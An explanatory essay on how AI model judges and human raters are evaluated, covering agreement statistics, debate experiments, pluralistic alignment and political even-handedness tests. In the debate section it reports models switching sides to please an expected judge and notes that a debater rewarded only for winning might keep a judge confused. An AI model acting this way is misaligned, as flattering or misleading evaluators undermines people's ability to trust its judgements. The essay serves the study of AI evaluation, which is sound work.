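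The two panels seem to have rated different things. Between 18% and 34% of the variation in the experts' scores depended on which system had written the summary. For the crowd it was about 1%, which is what chance would produce, though their scores did vary with the news article. So the crowd's ratings would tell a developer almost nothing about which system wrote the best summaries. Checking that raters agree with one another is the usual safeguard against bad labels, but it wouldn't have exposed this problem, because both panels pass that check.

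Narayanan can't say why the panels differ. Both panels had the same instructions, but the experts rated everything twice and could see one another's first scores when they rated again, while the crowdworkers rated once and anonymously. The study also covers only one dataset and one family of judges. Hardly any datasets include separate ratings of the same items from two identifiable groups, so the study would be hard to repeat on other data.

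### When judges agree with each other more than people do

Researchers often measure agreement within a panel by Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters and for scores as well as yes-or-no answers:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same item, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings drawn at random from the whole dataset. For scores, disagreement can be measured as the squared difference between the two ratings. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and 0 when ratings of the same item are no more alike than ratings of different items.

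Alpha depends heavily on how much the items vary. If raters give 80% of answers a 5 and the rest a 4, two ratings drawn at random from all the answers differ 32% of the time. If two ratings of the same answer differ 29% of the time, alpha is 1 − 0.29/0.32, or about 0.09, although the raters are never more than a point apart. If raters differed by a point just as often on answers whose scores were spread evenly from 1 to 5, *D*ₑ would be 4 and alpha would be 0.93.

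This matters for interpreting *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues, 2026), a small study in which GPT-5.4 assessed recent European Court of Human Rights cases about freedom of expression. Three senior law students and three model judges (GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro) compared its reasoning with the court's. They rated how thoroughly GPT-5.4 handled each of four steps, such as deciding whether a restriction on speech was lawful and whether it was necessary in a democratic society.

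The model judges agreed with one another on thoroughness far more than the students did, with an alpha of 0.41 against 0.09. But the judges' scores correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the students' average. Raina and colleagues conclude that the judges' consistency reflects a pattern that models share, and that the judges can't stand in for people.

The students disagreed less than an alpha of 0.09 suggests. Their scores were within a point of each other 87% of the time, and the researchers attribute the low alpha to nearly all the scores being high. The judges marked more steps as missing, which counted as a score of 0, and the wider spread of scores helped raise their alpha. On conciseness, the other quality rated on a scale, the judges' alpha was 0.08, slightly below the students' 0.11.

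The weak correlations with the students are also less damning than they look, because no judge could have matched such noisy scores closely. A standard formula estimates the reliability of an average of *k* raters from the reliability *R* of one:

reliability of the average = *kR* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*R*)

Treating the students' alpha of 0.09 as *R* gives a reliability of 0.23 for three students. The highest correlation we can expect is the square root of that, about 0.48. This is a rough estimate, but by that standard GPT-5.5's 0.33 is respectable, while Claude Opus 4.7's 0.16 is still poor. Students and judges agreed about which of three prompts produced the best reasoning, so the judges may be adequate for comparing prompts even if their scores for single answers aren't.

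Alpha can also rise because raters influence one another. Narayanan reports that alpha among the SummEval experts rose from 0.41 in the first round to 0.71 after they had seen each other's scores. Some may have noticed real mistakes, and others may simply have gone along with the other raters.

### Whether a judge's doubts match people's

If a model judge were unsure about the same items that divide people, developers could use its uncertainty to find those items without hiring a panel. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, studied the probabilities that judges give to every possible score. Most users ignore these probabilities and take only the most likely score. A judge might, for example, give one answer a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5, and give another a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 2. The most likely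 score is 4 for both, but the averages are 4.4 and 3.2. Using the average worked better than using the most likely score in every setting in the study.

A judge's probabilities contain useful information about quality. They are much less useful for predicting disagreement, since the spread of a judge's scores correlated only weakly with the spread of human raters' scores. Having the judge reason in writing before scoring also narrowed its spread, so a judge that reasons first may look certain about an item that evenly divides human raters.

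We have no strong reason to expect a model's uncertainty to match disagreement among human raters. A model may be uncertain about a calculation on which every expert would agree, and it may answer the satire request with complete confidence because its developer trained it to follow a fixed policy. The ordinary reward models that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested had a similar weakness. They did no better than chance at distinguishing disputed pairs of answers from undisputed ones.

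### Judging research proposals

Expert judgement is hardest to replace where experts can't check the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested models on one such task, choosing the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and then revised their scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs whose labels the researchers felt strongly about. Human researchers would match these labels an estimated 77% of the time, while the best model, Claude Fable 5, matched 60%.

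With only 92 pairs, someone flipping a coin would score between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time, so even the best model's result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

The 77% agreement was measured after raters had discussed the proposals and less confident labels had been removed, so agreement on an ordinary pair is probably lower. Discussion can make people agree without making them more accurate. In the debate experiments by Carro and colleagues, discussion raised judges' confidence but didn't change their accuracy. One reader of *TASTE* on LessWrong objected that people seemed to have spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had used little reasoning and no web search. With more time, both might have chosen differently. The labels also record which proposal researchers preferred, which isn't necessarily the one that would have led to better research.

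### What to report with an agreement figure

An agreement figure means little unless readers know who the raters were, what instructions they had and how divided they were. For coherence in SummEval, it would be true but incomplete to report only that the judge's scores correlated 0.57 with human ratings. The report should explain that this human rating was the average of three experts, who rated summaries from 1 to 5 and had seen one another's first scores. It should also include the correlation of 0.72 between a single expert and the other two, which shows that the judge is somewhat worse than another expert would be, and the correlation of 0.03 with five crowdworkers who had the same instructions.

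The raters' division matters even when two judges have the same overall score. Imagine 100 items, with the raters unanimous on 60 and divided on 40:

| | Matches on unanimous items | Matches on divided items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge C | 57 of 60 | 23 of 40 | 80 |
| Judge D | 48 of 60 | 32 of 40 | 80 |

Judge D contradicts every rater on 12 items, while judge C does so on only three. On most of judge C's mismatches, some of the raters agreed with it. Judge C is therefore the better choice for most purposes, but a developer who sees only the two totals has no reason to prefer it. Comparing a judge with individual people can also make it look better than it is on divided items, because people match one another poorly there too. Elangovan and colleagues, whose work Narayanan cites, found this effect on items where the raters are uncertain.

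## Judging questions that have no agreed answer

Suppose someone who runs a small humour website asks an assistant for a satire of a religion. Two debaters argue before a judge, Alice for writing it and Bob for declining.

Bob first says that publishing the satire would be illegal where the user lives. Alice quotes the law, which allows it, and Bob drops the point. He then says the satire will make ordinary believers look stupid. Alice agrees that it shouldn't, and proposes a version that mocks only the religion's leaders and doctrines. She says nobody could be upset by that. Bob cites complaints about a similar piece, and Alice concedes that some believers will be hurt. They now agree about the law, the text and how readers are likely to react. They still disagree about whether the freedom to mock what other people hold sacred is worth that hurt, and no further fact would settle it.

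In the protocols with proofs, the human oracle would answer this last question. Suppose 80% of one group would say yes and 10% of another. If 60% of the panel comes from the first group and 40% from the second, the expected share of yes answers is

0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 10% = 52%

With equal numbers from each group, 45% vote yes. The majority verdict changes from yes to no, although the debate was the same and nobody changed their mind. A yes majority requires more than about 57% of the panel to come from the first group. Chance also matters, since a panel of 101 people picked at random from a population split 60/40 between the groups would have a majority for yes only about two-thirds of the time.

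The debate refuted a false claim about the law, which may have been some people's only reason for objecting, and it led to a less hurtful draft. It also identified the remaining disagreement, so the judge knows which question to answer. But it gave the judge no reason to prefer one panel to another. In training, the debaters might not make this much progress, because a debater who gains only by winning has little reason to concede anything. Bob might be more likely to win if he kept the judge unsure about the law, or appealed to whatever this judge cares about most.

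The debaters could instead argue about whether most adults in the country would want the assistant to write it, which a survey could check. The developer would then have to choose a population rather than a panel.

### Debates without an answer key

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion. One was whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. Four models debated one another, and a weaker model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, chose the winner of each debate.

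The questions had no agreed answers, so the researchers measured how often each debater won and converted the results into Elo ratings. When both sides wrote at the same time, OpenAI's o3 won 80% of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. These figures measure how well a model persuades this judge. The experiment could not show whether the more persuasive model was right more often.

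The researchers also tested whether models argue better for what they believe. They asked each model every question five times and treated its most common answer as its belief. They began with 300 questions and dropped any where rewording changed a model's answer. All four debaters had higher ratings when they defended their own stated belief. The researchers take this as support for the idea that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie.

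A simpler explanation is that the judge already agreed with them. When both sides wrote at once, the judge chose the same side of an average question in 84.5% of debates, whichever models were arguing. Most models probably give the same answer to some of the questions, such as whether to look things up during an online exam. A debater defending a belief it shares with the judge will win more often even without arguing better. Carro and colleagues agree that the judge's prior beliefs seem to have mattered a lot.

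Their own comparison of single arguments supports the same conclusion. GPT-5 read pairs of arguments by the same model, one for the model's stated belief and one against it, without being told which was which. It rated the arguments against the belief as clearer, more relevant and better supported. The debaters may therefore have argued better for positions they didn't hold and still lost. Rewarding good arguments could also train a model in a different direction from rewarding wins.

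The models also tried to please the judge. Before some debates, a model read a description of a judge likely to disagree with it and could then choose its side. A model that had put duty above retribution, for example, read about a vindictive judge. Models often switched to the side they expected the judge to favour, but rarely switched without a description. The real judge had instructions to be objective, so the experiment shows what the models expected to work but doesn't test whether switching would win over the judge described.

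When the debaters took turns, the second speaker could answer the first speaker's latest argument and had the last word. Each pair of models held 290 of these debates, and in five of the six pairings the second speaker won significantly more than half. To avoid this advantage, the developer can have the debaters write at the same time, as they did in the other half of the study, or accept a verdict only if it is the same in both speaking orders.

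### What people would say on reflection

Some people think the assistant should do what people would want after thinking it through. Geoffrey Irving and Amanda Askell defended a version of this view in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019). They argued that people's first answers can rest on ignorance or bias. They proposed experiments with people in every role of a debate, to find out how much debate improves human judgement before anyone relies on it to train AI systems. The satire debate shows why the view is appealing, since anyone who objected only because of the law would now change their mind.

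A question is contested when two people can think carefully about it and still disagree. Reflection then produces two answers, and the developer still has to choose a panel. Nobody can observe what a person would conclude after unlimited thought. In practice, someone has to decide when the thinking stops, and a skilled debater can influence what the person concludes.

Defenders can reply that reflection is worth having even if it removes only some of the disagreement. Researchers can also partly test whether people have reached the view they would hold on reflection. If people's view changes when the debaters speak in the other order, or when different debaters make the same case, they haven't reached it. A verdict that passes this test may still be wrong.

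### Choosing whose votes count

If disagreement remains, a developer can look for a fair way to combine people's views. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) has the developer explicitly choose the makeup of a jury. The method trains a model on ratings from many people with known characteristics to predict how each of them would rate a new example. The developer then allocates the jury's seats, say six for one group and four for another. The system repeatedly draws jurors from those groups to fill the seats, averages their predicted ratings in each draw, and reports the median of the averages.

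In a field evaluation, practitioners chose diverse juries that changed 14% of the classifications, so the choice of jury matters in practice. There is no agreed answer to what a community should count as toxic, so the evaluation couldn't show whether the new classifications were better. The jurors' votes are also predictions based on old ratings, so the 80% and the 10% for the satire would not take the debate into account.

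LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, objects to training a model on average human preferences because averaging hides legitimate differences between people. LaCroix thinks developers should ask whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what trade-offs. The paper distinguishes the people who build, deploy or use a system from those it affects. In the satire case, the user and the developer belong to the first group, and the religion's believers mostly to the second. A system can suit one group while failing the other.

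LaCroix mentions jury learning as a method that keeps people's judgements distinct. It predicts each juror's judgement separately but then combines the predictions into one verdict, so the minority is still outvoted. Its advantage is that the developer has to say who is on the jury, so outsiders can object. The developer also needs to disclose the voting rule, because that can change the winner too, as with the Borda count.

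The best argument for a vote is that some decisions have to be the same for everyone. People may accept losing if they had a fair say and can reopen the question later. LaCroix reaches a similar conclusion, treating alignment as continuing governance in which affected communities can contest how developers set a system's objectives.

### Asking the public

Developers have tried letting the public help choose a model's principles. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research group, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on rules for a chatbot, and Anthropic trained a model on the rules that had broad support. The model was about as capable as a comparison model and showed less social bias on a standard test. Neither comparison measured whether the participants would have preferred the model trained on their rules.

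For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each read 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking then ranked the same answers by OpenAI's published rules, the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time on average, and agreement was high on honesty and fairness. People disagreed with the model mostly about the limits of speech, including political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience.

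This is some evidence against LaCroix's argument that the values shared by many people become too abstract to guide a system. The participants often agreed about particular answers, which are concrete enough to guide one. But the 80% also depends on how GPT-5 Thinking interprets the rules. OpenAI admits that the Spec leaves room for interpretation and that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably affected how it interpreted them.

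Proposed changes to the rules came from a researcher who read the responses and a reasoning model used to find patterns in the disagreements. OpenAI adopted some of them after an internal review that also considered safety and practical limits, and it was less willing to change its highest-ranking rules. Participants were consulted, but OpenAI made the decisions and didn't check the final proposals with them.

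OpenAI also focused on preferences that the crowd shared and left disagreement among participants to future research. Anthropic's 2023 project kept the principles that had broad support. Both are sensible ways to find rules that most people accept, but they set aside cases like the satire, where a developer most needs guidance.

### Statements that both sides can accept

A mediator can look for something both groups would endorse instead of choosing between them. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes an AI mediator called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Members of a group write their opinions on a social or political issue. The system drafts a statement for the whole group, the members criticise it, and the system revises it. The researchers trained the system with a reward model to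 write statements that win as much approval from the group as possible.

Tessler and colleagues report that, in experiments with 5,734 participants, people preferred the AI mediator's statements to those of human mediators and rated them as clearer, more informative and less biased. Many people changed their views afterwards and moved closer together. Groups that only shared opinions with one another didn't become less divided, so the mediation seems to have mattered. The researchers also found that the statements gave dissenting views a prominent place and didn't simply repeat the majority's.

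These results measure approval and agreement, which the researchers also trained the system to produce. A statement can win approval by avoiding the point in dispute. Both groups in the satire example might endorse "satire should aim at powerful institutions, not at ordinary believers", but that wouldn't settle whether the assistant should write a piece that will hurt some believers anyway. The high ratings for clarity and information suggest that the statements weren't merely vague, but a clear statement can still leave a question out. When a factual claim is disputed, a group may also move towards agreement on the wrong answer.

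Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* accepts the findings but argues that AI should support the human relationships in democratic participation. If part of the value of deliberation is that people learn to deal with opponents, a good statement written by a machine doesn't replace that. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* also notes that little research has tested whether AI mediation tools work.

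### Several answers, or the user's choice

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three alternatives to having an assistant settle on one view. The assistant can present the range of reasonable answers, take on the perspective a user asks for, or give different answers in the proportions found in a population.

Presenting the range of opinions works well when a user asks whether satire of religion is acceptable, but badly when the user asks for the satire itself, because an assistant that replies with a survey of them has in effect declined. If it writes the piece and mentions why some people object, it has taken Alice's side.

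Someone also has to decide which answers count as reasonable. If a developer includes every view that many people hold, the assistant will present a false claim about masks as one side of a debate. Defenders can answer that developers can use evidence to decide many of these cases. That works for masks, but developers can't use evidence alone to decide whether it is reasonable to want all satire of religion banned.

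The remaining option is to let the user decide, which respects the person who asked and avoids making one company the judge of what millions of people may write. The main objection is that the believers aren't in the conversation. OpenAI raises a similar problem with its own survey, in which people judged single answers without having to consider effects such as large-scale political persuasion.

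One reply is that a draft hurts nobody until a person publishes it, and others can criticise or sue that person. This is convincing for one humour website but much less so for an automated system that posts thousands of satires a day. Developers also still have to choose when they leave the choice to users, because a user who never changes the defaults gets the developer's answer. OpenAI thinks no single set of behaviours will suit everyone, but it also calls a model's defaults powerful.

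### Grading political even-handedness

OpenAI and Anthropic combine these last two approaches for politics. Their models are supposed to give balanced information by default and to help people of any political leaning. Both companies published tests of this in late 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that the Trump administration was stepping up a campaign against what it called "woke AI" at the time. Both tests use model judges.

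OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 questions covering 100 topics from five political angles. The angles range from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 Thinking grades each answer from 0 to 1 for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% better. Strongly charged liberal questions affected the answers most.

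OpenAI wrote the questions, the rubric, the rules behind the rubric and the reference answers it used to check the grader. GPT-5 Thinking was one of the models graded. The company gives no figure for how well the grader agrees with people of different political views. Even the reference answers didn't score zero for bias, so either they contain some bias or the grader finds bias that isn't there. Edwards (2025) objects in *OpenAI wants to stop ChatGPT from validating users' political views* that OpenAI never defines bias and instead measures a set of behaviours it wants to stop.

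OpenAI also estimates that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Readers can learn little from that figure about bias in political conversations, because most responses aren't about politics. If one response in a thousand were about politics, nearly 10% of those could be biased and the estimate would still be correct.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing positions, such as asking for a persuasive essay for each party's healthcare policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 compares the two responses for depth, engagement and strength of evidence. It also checks whether a response acknowledges opposing views and whether the model refused. The even-handedness scores were 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 95% for Claude Opus 4.1, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5,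 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

Comparing an assistant's responses to paired requests avoids having to decide which position is correct. A tester could ask for satires of two religions and see whether the assistant treats them alike. People who disagree about whether it should write either one might still agree that it shouldn't write only one. But equal treatment is the wrong standard if one side relies on a false claim, because the assistant would have to invent evidence to give both sides equally strong support. Someone still has to choose the topics for which balance is appropriate.

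The rankings are even less informative than the small differences suggest. Claude ran with a system prompt (standing instructions a model receives before a conversation) that told it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none. Anthropic also trains Claude on traits such as not being identifiable as conservative or liberal, so Claude, as the grader, has learned much the same ideal that the rubric describes.

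Anthropic found that its grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, agreed with Claude Opus 4.1 on 94% of pairs and with GPT-5 on 92%, while human graders in a similar evaluation agreed on 85%. Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation* gives a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.76 for two Claude graders. If that kappa describes the same comparison as the 94%, the two graders would have agreed on about 75% of pairs by chance, because most pairs got the same verdict. With the same rate of chance agreement, the human graders' 85% would be a kappa of 0.4.

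The higher figures show that models are more consistent than people, as Anthropic says. But people may disagree about even-handedness because they hold different views of what is fair, and the models' agreement could just reflect one of those views. Anthropic doesn't say who the human graders were or how often Claude agreed with them.

The model graders didn't always apply the rubric the same way either. In Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, which covers 250 prompts, the graders' even-handedness results differed most for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed pairs that Claude failed, in which one response was polite and neutral but didn't do what the user asked. The two graders' average scores for the tested models correlated at 0.86, but with only six models, the true correlation could plausibly be from about 0.2 to 0.98.

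Choosing judges with different political leanings doesn't solve the problem by itself. *PoliticsBench* (2026) used three model judges that its results had placed on the right, on the left and near the centre. They agreed closely, with kappas of 0.84 to 0.91, yet they didn't put a deliberately balanced text at the centre of the scale. Checking judges against people can also miss this kind of shared error. In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), three volunteers from the researchers' lab rated the political lean of 100 responses, and the average score of three model judges correlated with their ratings at 0.626. That correlation would be the same if every judge's score moved one point to the left.

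Anthropic has kept using its test. *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 still has a section on even-handedness. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) refers to the 2025 evaluation without giving new scores. Other researchers have applied Anthropic's rubric outside American English. *Clash of Languages* (2026) reports that models' political neutrality shifts with the language of the prompt. The grader read responses in each language under English instructions, so some of the shift could come from the grader.

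Anthropic is also working with three outside organisations, including the Foundation for American Innovation and a free-speech think tank at Vanderbilt University, on a broader review of how its models handle free expression. Having people with opposed politics grade the same responses would be a better check than another model judge. Someone would still have to choose how many people to invite from each side, and a 60/40 panel could again reach a different verdict from a 50/50 one.
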